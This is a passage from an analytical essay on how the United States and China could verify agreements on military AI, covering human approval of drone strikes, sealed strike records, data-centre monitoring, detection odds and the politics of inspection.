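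Written policy is the easiest evidence to find, but the American and Chinese policies are both loose. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require anyone to approve each attack. China's 2022 working paper, listed in UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), described an unacceptable autonomous weapon by five features, including that nobody can stop it once it has started. A drone with an off switch would not fit that description, even if it chose its own targets. Either country could therefore follow its published policy and still let a drone decide which lorry to attack.

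Procedures depend on equally vague definitions. The original American directive relied on a human operator "selecting" the target. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) asked whether the operator had to mark the target on a screen or could simply say "Go" when the software had found only one. Their own standard, written for a group of scientists who want a ban, is much stricter and would require the commander to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. That would rule out much of the target-recognition software that both armies are buying, and neither president has suggested going so far.

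Gubrud and Altmann warn that if a drone can already find and track targets by itself, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting. This weakens the evidence from both system design and training. An army could spend years teaching crews to approve every strike and then load software that doesn't wait for their approval.

### Missiles, germs, data centres and drones

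Governments have limited some dual-use technologies but failed to limit others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute the difference to two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how its owner develops and deploys it, and how quickly the owner could convert it. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

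Low distinguishability requires a verifier to look more closely, and high integration makes that more dangerous for the inspected state because inspectors will also see things unrelated to the agreement. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) describe the same trade-off in AI arms control, where information that proves compliance may also help an enemy decide where to attack.

Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 weapon technologies on the two properties and found that states almost never reached agreements where distinguishability was low and integration high, a combination they call the "dead zone". They did not classify data centres, but their definitions suggest how data centres would be classified.

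| Case | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How integrated is it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes | Little | Treaties from the 1970s, at first without inspections |
| Biotechnology | No | Little in armed forces, deeply in the economy | A ban with no means of verification |
| AI data centres | No | Deeply in both | No agreement |
| AI inside weapons | Not from the outside | Deeply in both | No agreement |

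Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union launched its spacecraft with the same boosters, from the same facilities. Washington therefore demanded inspections of both programmes, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets had become larger and different from the missiles. American intelligence could easily distinguish them, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

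When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans said they would not use the shuttle as a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove this. The United States would have the same difficulty today if China asked it to prove that an American drone will never attack without its operator's approval.

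A ban on using data centres for military purposes would fall in the dead zone, but a cap on the number of chips would be much easier to verify because the chips' purpose wouldn't matter.

Vaynman and Volpe expect the information problem to defeat controls on military AI even if both sides want them. Their historical evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Their cases exclude components and enabling technologies, and AI is largely an enabling technology. They also count the absence of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, although governments seem to have had little reason to want one. More importantly, they compare military with civilian use, but a drone carrying a missile is clearly military. The verifier must determine whether it waits for an officer's approval before firing, which its appearance doesn't show.

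One suggestion is to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology falls in the dead zone. The 1925 Geneva Protocol did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. The disadvantage is that other states can respond only after the damage is done.

### Sealing the record of an attack

Gubrud and Altmann have the most developed proposal for checking behaviour. They want each army to record every attack in a way that it can't alter later, because they accept that nobody can verify in advance that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. Altmann updated the scheme in *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

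Suppose a drone destroys a lorry and the other side claims that nobody approved the attack. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The drone records when it fired.
2. A program calculates a *hash* from the recording. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from it.
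3. A "glass box" at the control station, so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time. The station also sends them to a similar box on the drone, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. An international body collects the hashes during regular inspections, while the army keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, when the recording no longer matters to the fighting, the body asks to see it and calculates the hash again. If the codes match, nobody has changed the file since the attack.

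The times matter too, because an operator's command stamped 14:03:22 can't have caused a drone to fire at 14:03:20. For a drone that destroys itself on impact, the control station would store the drone's data just before the strike.

Inspectors could investigate disputed attacks or choose records at random. If an army made 10,000 drone attacks and 100 of the records were bad, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record. If only ten were bad, the chance would be about 26%. Both figures assume that the inspectors could recognise a bad record.

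A matching hash proves that nobody changed the recording after sealing it, but the recording could still be misleading. An army could order a soldier to press the button whenever the software prompted him, and the video of his hands would be genuine. But the record would also show how long he took. If he approved 500 targets in a row within two seconds each, inspectors would know that he had barely reviewed them, which they couldn't learn from a written policy.

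Jamming is a more serious problem. If an enemy cuts the radio link just after an operator approves a strike, the drone's box may never receive the code, and an honest army's records will look the same as a dishonest one's. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that autonomous weapons can operate where the signal between user and system is lost. Records would therefore be missing most often where an army had the strongest reason to let its drones act alone.

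Altmann suggests looking for attacks that happened too fast or involved too many separate groups of drones for the available operators. If 200 drones hit 200 different targets within ten minutes, one operator would have had three seconds for each target, and ten operators would have had 30 seconds. Inspectors could ask for records from all the control stations involved. The army might reply that an officer had approved the whole list of targets the day before, and the agreement would have to specify whether that counted.

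The scheme covers the firing of a weapon, so it would not reveal who decided to start a war. Bessent spoke of launching major operations as well. A headquarters could in principle seal its records of what the software recommended and what the commander chose, but those records would contain its war plans. Even for drones, the hardware exists only as a concept, and Altmann writes that researchers still need to study systematically how a state might cheat. He considers the technical and financial obstacles small compared with the political one.

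### Inspecting part of the software

Altmann thinks checking a drone's software before it is used is practically hopeless, because armies would refuse to show inspectors the code and could load a different version after they left. Mittelsteadt is more hopeful in *AI Verification* (CSET, 2021), because he would have armies show inspectors much less of the code.

A drone has separate subsystems for navigation, communications, targeting and firing. Mittelsteadt proposes opening only the critical ones to inspectors, such as the subsystem that releases the weapon. These would be "verification zones", and inspectors would trace where the weapon-release subsystem gets its instructions. Everything secret would stay in "quarantine zones", and the inspectors would assume that AI might control anything in them. If a quarantined part could send the instruction to fire, the drone would fail the inspection.

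Inspectors could also look for AI chips and see which subsystems they control, though a drone without such chips could still run a small vehicle-recognition program on an ordinary processor. To catch later changes, they could keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a hash of the drone's code on the next visit. Mittelsteadt also suggests monitoring the faint radiation that electronics give off when they run a program, since an unusual pattern might mean someone had altered the code.

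Eavesdroppers can use the same kind of radiation to steal information, so an army would be reluctant to let a rival attach such a monitor to its weapons. War on the Rocks argues that this problem recurs with AI, because each assurance may expose something valuable and solving one verification problem can make another worse.

The zones also do not cover the drone's control station. Inspectors might establish that a drone fires only on a command from the station, but a program there could have sent that command. They would need something like Gubrud and Altmann's recordings to show that a person sent it. Mittelsteadt presents his methods as possibilities for engineers to develop, so they should not count as tools a negotiator could use today.

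### Watching exercises

Mittelsteadt mentions control demonstrations as another option without developing it. An army could jam one of its own drones in front of foreign officers, who would watch it break off its attack and fly home. This would prove that the drone can behave as promised, but it would be very weak evidence of how it would behave in a war, because an army that meant to cheat could stage the same demonstration and change the software afterwards.

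Large exercises are harder to fake, since hundreds of crews would have to practise a procedure that their commanders meant to abandon. Altmann wants states to admit observers to manoeuvres and allow inspections of bases, as European countries have done for conventional forces. States would also exchange photographs of each type of uncrewed weapon and declare its size.

Observers could catch a unit breaking a promise to have an officer approve every strike, but if the unit kept the promise, they would know only how it had behaved that day.

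The rules for conventional forces would not cover every exercise. Under the Vienna Document, which covers Europe and includes the United States but not China, a country generally has to invite observers to an exercise only if at least 13,000 troops take part. A drone unit could practise with a few dozen and not have to invite any. A 1999 US law is another obstacle, because it restricts Pentagon exchanges that would expose advanced combat operations to the PLA.

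Intelligence services can watch some exercises without an invitation. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive tests, which a state would struggle to conceal. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they combine their sealed records with routine inspections and national intelligence, and think the combination should be a sufficient deterrent. That is too optimistic for small drones, because a satellite could photograph a test without showing whether a person was in control. Listening for radio signals might help, since a drone that attacks without receiving any may be acting alone, but it may also be following instructions that someone loaded before take-off.

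### Counting drones instead

Negotiators could limit the number of armed drones or launchers instead of restricting software. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 similarly capped the tonnage of warships. They had no inspections, because intelligence services could tell from guns, armour and methods of construction which ships were military.

Altmann would have preferred a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors can see a bomb bay or a missile mounting under a wing without reading any code. But he thinks it is too late, since around 40 countries now have armed drones. A cap would be more realistic. The United States and China could each declare how many large armed drones they had and where they kept them, and part of each list could be checked by satellite.

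Small drones would escape such a cap. Vaynman and Volpe classify drones as easy to distinguish until about 2006 and hard to distinguish since, partly because cheap commercial models became common. A soldier can turn one into a weapon by attaching a grenade. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Many of those drones are small models of this kind, which satellites could not count.

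A cap on the number of drones doesn't keep humans in control. A country could stay within a limit of 1,000 and let all of them choose their own targets. But the cap would limit the harm if the promise of human control turned out to be false. Exceeding it would also take longer than breaking that promise, because the country would have to build more drones rather than just update their software.

### Why data centres look easier

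*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of agreement, deliberately assuming that cheating would be easy and that armies would use AI for secret work. The researchers judged that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. They rated the ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" at the time and only "limited" after the same five years. They expect detailed rules on how weapons behave to face severe political obstacles as well as technical ones.

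The optimistic rating for data centres is surprising because Vaynman and Volpe's measures put them in the dead zone. The disagreement is largely about whether a state has to reveal its secrets to prove that it is complying. Harack and colleagues propose special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate facility that both sides have inspected. Sensitive data would be examined in that facility, and the other government would learn only whether the computing had followed the rules. If this works, a deeply integrated technology could be inspected without exposing everything connected to it.

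Limits on military use are much harder to check on a drone than in a data centre. A data centre stays in one place and has room for extra equipment, while a drone moves around and may lose contact. The drone's owner will also fear that any foreign device on board could reveal its position or disable it. The United States and China would both reasonably have this fear.

Much of military AI can be only partly verified. Software that drafts war plans or recommends targets may run in a data centre, but even a verifier who knew which model an army was using could not tell whether the general had thought about its advice.

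### Nuclear command

Xi and Biden's 2024 promise was about decisions to use nuclear weapons, which involve far fewer people and systems than drone warfare does. But governments guard their nuclear systems more closely than almost anything else they own.

Written policy is again the easiest part to find. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This went further than the 2024 promise because it also covered the information a president receives. Outsiders still can't check whether warning software already shapes that information in ways its users don't notice.

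In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if a nuclear attack killed the leadership. It stayed out of public view for eight years, until the American analyst Bruce Blair described it in 1993. By most accounts, sensors and computers did part of the work, but officers in a bunker still had to send the launch order. To confirm that those officers existed, foreigners had to rely on what former Soviet insiders said.

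Inspections are unlikely to help, because an inspector who learned how a launch order reaches a missile would also learn how to block it. Nuclear technology has low integration by Vaynman and Volpe's measure, so inspectors should learn few unrelated secrets. That is partly why New START could let them check the warheads on individual missiles. But low integration doesn't limit the harm that a single exposed secret could do.

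Checking a sealed record after a nuclear war would benefit nobody. The best available evidence would be indirect, such as published rules, consistent testimony from former launch officers, and talks in which each side described where people make decisions between the first warning and the launch. Kitsch Liao told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Officers from the two countries could work through such scenarios together without revealing their codes or communication links, though neither side could verify that the other was describing its real procedures.

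### America's new drone command

On 30 September 2026, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. He said it would spread autonomous and robotic systems across the American armed forces in "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history", according to Weeks (2026) in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, published by the campaigning website Antiwar.com.

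A Chinese analyst could easily read too much into news of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare command. The Straits Times wrote in its headline that the Pentagon "creates" the command, but Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, describes a plan. Weeks reports that the Pentagon hopes to launch the command by October 2027 and needs Congress's approval. The command's stated purpose is also narrower than its name suggests. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, writes that the command is meant to address a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology.

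The announcement is good evidence that the United States wants many more autonomous systems quickly, but weak evidence that it intends to let them attack without approval. An army that planned to keep an officer in charge of every strike would also want cheap drones. If the PLA announced a command with the same name, many American analysts would probably make the same mistake and treat it as proof of bad faith.

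Checking the five claims gives mixed results for the United States. Its written policy is public, but the rules of engagement for a particular operation and the code in the weapons are usually secret. The armed forces publicise many exercises, but they choose what to show.

States also keep records of use secret, although outsiders can sometimes challenge the official account. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake in September, after journalists had visited the site and examined security-camera footage. The journalists could show who had died, but not how the operators had reached their decision. People had approved the strike, which shows that human control does not always prevent terrible errors.

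### Promises that someone could check

Some claims can already be checked. Each government can see whether the other has published a rule on human approval, and analysts can use satellite images to count large launchers and some of the aircraft parked in the open. If the host agrees, observers could begin attending exercises without any new technology.

A promise that an officer will approve each drone strike could be checked only after the strike, and only if the army had installed sealed recorders beforehand. Without them, an enemy might still detect an extreme violation from the speed of an attack or from software recovered in the wreckage. Nobody can verify that a drone will never receive different software, that commanders think carefully about a machine's advice, or that a leader will keep people in charge of a future war.

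Bessent's wordings do badly by this standard. No one could check a promise that a human will take part in every military decision involving AI. A government could hardly break a promise that no major operation will begin without "a human being involved", because people already take part in starting almost any operation. A more useful promise would be that a named officer will approve each target before a weapon fires and that the army will keep a sealed record of the approval.

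Governments sometimes keep promises that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, though neither ban has any compliance measures. But armies gave up little when they accepted those bans. They would give up more by requiring drones to wait for an officer's approval, because a drone that doesn't wait can fire first. An army that expects its enemy to use such drones will be reluctant to make its own wait.

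## Deciding how much evidence is enough

A government that agrees to limit military AI can never be certain that its rival is keeping the agreement. Satellites miss buildings, informants are rare, and the rival's army writes its own records. Verifiers can still estimate how likely these sources, taken together, are to reveal a violation. The government then has to decide whether that likelihood is high enough to sign the agreement.

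### Combining sources

Suppose an agreement bans undeclared AI data centres above a certain size, and one side builds one anyway. Over a year, satellites have a 50% chance of revealing it, trade and bank records 40%, and insiders 30%. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the three sources fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the site is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%, so the chance that at least one reveals it is 79%.

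Three sources that need the inspected state's permission may do much worse together, even if each is just as good by itself. Suppose the verifier instead uses site visits, operators' logs and interviews, with the same overall chances of detecting a violation: 50%, 40% and 30%. The violator can defeat all three at once by keeping foreigners away from the site. If it does this 45% of the time, and the sources work independently the rest of the time, their combined chance of detection is only about 54%. The logs and interviews add about four percentage points to the visits' 50%, because they usually fail when the visits fail.

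The ten newspapers under one censor had the same weakness. A mediocre source that the other government can't suppress may be worth more than several good ones that it can. In this example, adding an independent source with a 30% chance would raise the combined chance from 54% to 68%.

Whether such a figure would deter cheating depends on what the violator stands to gain. Suppose a violation is worth G if nobody detects it and costs L if somebody does. With a detection probability of p, cheating pays on average if:

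(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the chance of detection is 79%, a penalty slightly over a quarter of the gain from cheating undetected makes cheating a loss on average. At 54%, the penalty has to be about 85% of that gain. A government that expected a secret AI programme to win it a war might not be deterred in either case.

The evidence also has to arrive in time. If the data centre ran for two years and the second year's search was independent of the first, the chance of finding it would rise to about 96%. But a site with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run in about a month, by the earlier estimate, and its owner could then copy the model elsewhere. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for War on the Rocks, points out that detection at that stage provides information but no warning.

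### Ten false alarms for one real one

Monitoring also throws suspicion on innocent sites. Suppose a country has 500 large computing sites, one of which breaks the agreement, and the monitoring system wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ones. It will flag about ten innocent sites and has a 79% chance of flagging the guilty one. Any particular alarm is then right only about 7% of the time:

0.79 ÷ (0.79 + 499 × 0.02) ≈ 0.07

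About 13 alarms in 14 would be false, or all of them if nobody was cheating. A minister who hears that the system clears 98% of innocent sites could still easily take an alarm as near proof.

False accusations do lasting damage. In 1993 the United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, which Beijing denied. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. Washington declined to apologise, and Chinese commentators still cite the case as an example of American bullying. Ten such episodes a year would probably end any agreement.

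An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone makes an accusation. This second stage could be *managed access*, an inspection under rules that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. Suppose the inspectors correctly identify a site that violates the agreement 90% of the time and wrongly flag a compliant one 5% of the time.

| Stage | Innocent sites under suspicion | Chance that the guilty site is under suspicion | Chance that a suspected site is guilty |
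|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring of 500 sites | About 10 | 79% | 7% |
| Visits to the flagged sites | About 0.5 | 71% | 59% |

The visits make an accusation far more reliable, but they also lower the chance of catching the violator, because inspectors sometimes wrongly clear a site. Even a 59% chance that the accusation is correct would be too low for most governments to act on in public without further evidence.

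The table also assumes that the visits don't repeat the mistakes of remote monitoring. This assumption is reasonable for a bitcoin mine that looks like a data centre from above, since an inspector inside would soon see the difference. It is less reasonable for a site that does secret but permitted military work, because its owner may refuse to open some rooms and will look guilty as a result.

### Access that helps an attacker

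Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this reluctance explains much of the history of arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), they observe that two rivals could usually save money by limiting their weapons together, yet seldom do. A state will sign only if it can see enough of its rival's forces to be confident that the rival is complying, but the rival will admit inspectors only if what they see would not help an enemy in a war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely grant, no agreement is possible, even if both sincerely want one.

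After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons until December 1998, when American and British forces bombed the country. American newspapers reported soon afterwards that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct the inspectors besides hiding weapons.

To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. According to Daley, the inspector could also use the answers to work out how quickly the country could mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites serve its security agencies.

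Americans have been frank about wanting this kind of knowledge. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a July event at which Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, defended talking to China about AI. She said talks let Washington see China's successes and failures, and asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand its vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was addressing an American audience, but a Chinese official reading her remarks would have had good reason to disclose very little.

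### How one problem worsens another

Daley argues that in AI this problem and several others reinforce one another. His example is a US–China agreement under which each country would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. The agreement would set no caps, so both countries could keep building, but neither would surprise the other.

Even this modest agreement could become harder to keep as the monitoring improved. Daley describes a circle:

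1. A government fears that monitoring will expose its laboratories' secrets, so it restricts what inspectors see.
2. The inspectors have less to go on and are less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use the doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. The stricter checks revive the original fear.

Better software makes the second step easier but the first harder. A program that can detect a forbidden training run in a year of power readings may also reveal how often a laboratory experiments and how reliable its chips are. The laboratory therefore has to consider what future software could find in the data it hands over today. More efficient training methods may also let a run below the threshold produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch, which gives opponents another argument.

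No AI agreement exists to test this claim against, and Cold War history offers evidence on both sides. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and monitored what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both sides feared spying, but neither shut the inspectors out. Routine checks can also reduce suspicion, which may make further checks easier to accept.

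But earlier in those negotiations, the United States had demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere. When Moscow began to accept such inspections, Washington backed down because its own intelligence agencies and arms companies didn't want Soviet visitors. So the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe is not limited to states that control what their citizens publish. Watching a factory gate was acceptable partly because inspectors could answer a narrow question without having free access to the factory. Watching the exits of a data centre is harder because the forbidden product can leave through a cable.

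Daley also says his agreement would fail altogether if one country believed that a temporary lead in AI would become permanent and decisive, because that country would have no reason to warn its rival that it was about to take the lead. Monitoring can reassure governments that already want restraint, but it can't give them the motive for it.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year. Washington wanted seven, having lowered its demand from 20 partly because the instruments had improved.

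A hypothetical example shows why the number of inspections mattered. Suppose instruments narrow a year's tremors to ten suspicious ones, and inspectors choose at random which to visit. If one of the ten is a secret test, three visits have a 30% chance of finding it and seven have a 70% chance. If five are tests, three visits have a 92% chance of finding at least one, and seven are certain to. Three visits would therefore probably detect a programme of repeated tests but would probably miss a single test.

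A seismologist can supply those percentages but can't say whether a single secret test would matter. That depends on how much a government thinks its rival could learn from one explosion and how badly the government wants the treaty. Daley takes the 1963 dispute as evidence that what counts as adequate verification is a political choice within limits that science sets. The two sides disagreed about both the number of inspections and how they would work. They gave up on the full ban, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

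Politicians can also exploit real uncertainty. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to describe the argument over "decoupling", in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheating state could dig the cavity, contain the blast and leave no other trace, while supporters stressed how hard each step would be. Both sides defended their positions with technical arguments, though the technical evidence could not settle the dispute.

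A limit on AI would be treated the same way. Someone will always be able to describe a training run split between enough small sites to escape notice, or a drone whose software changes after the inspectors leave. Both are possible, and the previous sections give reasons to take them seriously. But no past treaty could rule out every evasion, so rejecting a limit on AI because it can't either is a political choice, as is dismissing all such risks.

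### Answers without secrets

One way to ease Coe and Vaynman's dilemma is to tell the verifier whether the state is complying without revealing the information behind that answer. Daley calls this *filterability*. The inspected government should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and check for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

Software may do this better than people can. An inspector who walks through a data centre remembers what she sees, but both sides can read a short program line by line and confirm that it reports only a yes or a no. Harack's Lawfare article *AI Verification* (2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The parties agreed on code and ran it on private data from more than one of them, without any party showing its data to the others. This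 method also protects the verifier, who may have secrets too. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the test in advance could train the model to pass it.

The demonstration used a kind of technology that already protects customers' data on rented computers. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but he concedes its designers did not build it to withstand a great power. For state secrets, he returns to the jointly inspected facility he and his colleagues proposed in 2025, which nobody has built.

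In principle, the same method could check sealed records of drone strikes. A program could read every record and report whether an officer had approved each strike before the weapon fired, without revealing where the strikes took place. The result would still depend on the army having recorded every strike honestly.

Even yes-or-no answers can leak information. If a laboratory certifies each week whether it has used more than a certain amount of computing, its rival gets 52 answers a year, and the pattern may reveal when the laboratory trains its models. Daley wants researchers to test for such leaks by asking the same question repeatedly and combining the answers with other data. He notes that recent work has reduced unnecessary disclosure in six limited tasks, but he regards it as conjecture that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

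The other remedy is for states to test verification methods together before their negotiators take positions. From 1976, while governments were still far from a treaty, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted much of its work. AI changes too fast for a 20-year trial, so Daley suggests short exercises, at first perhaps unofficial or run separately in each country. These would measure what a verification system detects, what sensitive information it exposes and how quickly it raises an alarm.

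He would also have a jointly trusted panel test possible evasions under conditions agreed in advance, and publish its margins of error while keeping the methods secret. This would make it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever agreement came close, though politicians could still argue about what counts as adequate. For military AI, the two armies might begin with a trial using an obsolete drone and a sealed recorder, which would expose few secrets if it went wrong.

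### Openness about intentions

Chinese officials have long maintained that openness about intentions matters more than openness about capabilities. Their usual example is China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which dates from its first nuclear test in October 1964. They present it as a more important kind of transparency than publishing the number of China's warheads.

A weaker state has a sensible reason to hold this view. If a country has 20 missiles and its enemy knows the number and the locations, the enemy can plan to destroy them all before any is launched. If the enemy thinks there may be 30, it can never be sure it has found them all. The Chinese nuclear specialist Li Bin has given roughly this explanation for Beijing's reticence about numbers. A country with thousands of warheads can safely publish the total, and doing so may even frighten its enemies.

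The United States usually replies that a state can change its intentions overnight but needs years to build missiles. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review said that China's secrecy about the pace and scope of its nuclear programmes raised questions about what it intended to do with them. The United States published the size of its own stockpile that year, but has not done so every year since.

China's argument was more persuasive when it had only a few dozen long-range missiles. It now has 320 silos in three fields, so it is no longer protecting a handful of weapons from a surprise attack, although it still has fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. In AI, however, Beijing could again claim to be the weaker side. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in developing its own chips. He had reason to stress the gap because he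 was defending American export controls. But if he was right, a full count of China's advanced chips would show Washington how well those controls were working.

The American reply is also weaker for military AI than it was for missiles. Counting drones and chips cannot show whether an officer will approve each strike, so both governments have to learn something about the other's intentions, as China recommends. But statements of intention deserve the least credit when they come from a state that controls public speech. If Beijing wants credit for being open about its intentions, it could publish the orders that tell its officers who must approve an attack, which would not reveal where its missiles are. It would also have to accept some way of checking that the published orders were the real ones.

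### Who inspects

Even a well-designed check needs somebody to carry it out. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre examined 99 methods of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties sometimes inspected each other, sometimes created a new organisation to do it, and sometimes used inspectors from an existing one.

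An institution supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time in agreements with more than two members, but only 4.9% of the time in two-country agreements, where the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. This is partly because two countries need only two inspection teams, while 50 countries inspecting one another would create 2,450 pairings of inspector and inspected. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. These figures show which arrangements governments were willing to accept, but not which caught more cheating. Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia probably account for much of the two-country data.

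On this record, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would most likely have American and Chinese officers inspecting each other. It might also borrow two kinds of Cold War clause, one forbidding interference with satellites and other national technical means, and the other forbidding concealment. All ten clauses of the first kind in the data, and all seven of the second, come from two-country treaties. Either clause would expose fewer Chinese and American secrets than a visit would, and the ban on concealment would make hiding something a violation in itself. China's tarpaulins on Mischief Reef broke no agreement, but under such a ban, covering a declared drone launcher might be a violation.

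Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new international organisation for an AI treaty with many members. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because countries are reluctant to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a surprise inspection, although the treaty allows it.

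Because of false alarms, automatic triggers in the example would send inspectors to about ten innocent sites for every guilty one. The visits might do less diplomatic harm if everyone understood that a formula had chosen the sites, much as travellers resent a random search less than being singled out. But each visit would still reveal what the site was doing.

Staffing the inspectorate would also be difficult, because inspectors at the nuclear and chemical bodies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate would have to revise its procedures every year or two as the technology changed. It would also need American consent, but Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military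 SI*.

### When the checks fall short

If no available check meets a government's standard, it can settle for confidence-building measures, agree to a narrower limit or sign nothing.

Washington and Beijing have mostly chosen confidence-building so far. There is better evidence for their AI incident channel than for the Shenzhen promise, because Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House both announced the channel as something the two sides had agreed. Its model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. War on the Rocks recounts that the Americans used the hotline to avoid misunderstandings with Moscow during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Eight days before the 2016 American election, Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the vote.

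A false message on such a channel is as easy to send as a true one, but the channel can still be useful when both sides want to avoid an accidental war. If a Chinese drone crossed a boundary because of a software fault, Beijing would want Washington to know that nobody had ordered it. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran. A quick call could help in a case like that. But a government could also pass off a deliberate probe as a fault, and the other side would have no way to check.

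Either side can also abandon such measures with few consequences. Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document in 2023. China cancelled maritime safety talks with the American military in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed only in 2024. War on the Rocks adds that negotiating may become an end in itself, but that a state's departure from an agreed habit can give early warning of trouble. A missed notification is informative only if the two sides had been exchanging notifications regularly.

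The maritime talks are working again. According to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), officers from both countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how well they had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The Chinese defence ministry did not mention any discussion of AI in its account. Different parts of both governments handle the AI dialogue. Global Times reports in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first round took place within the two countries' trade consultations, so the people who discussed AI do not command drones. The officers in Shanghai could probably write a useful rule about how autonomous aircraft should behave near foreign ships if their leaders told them to.

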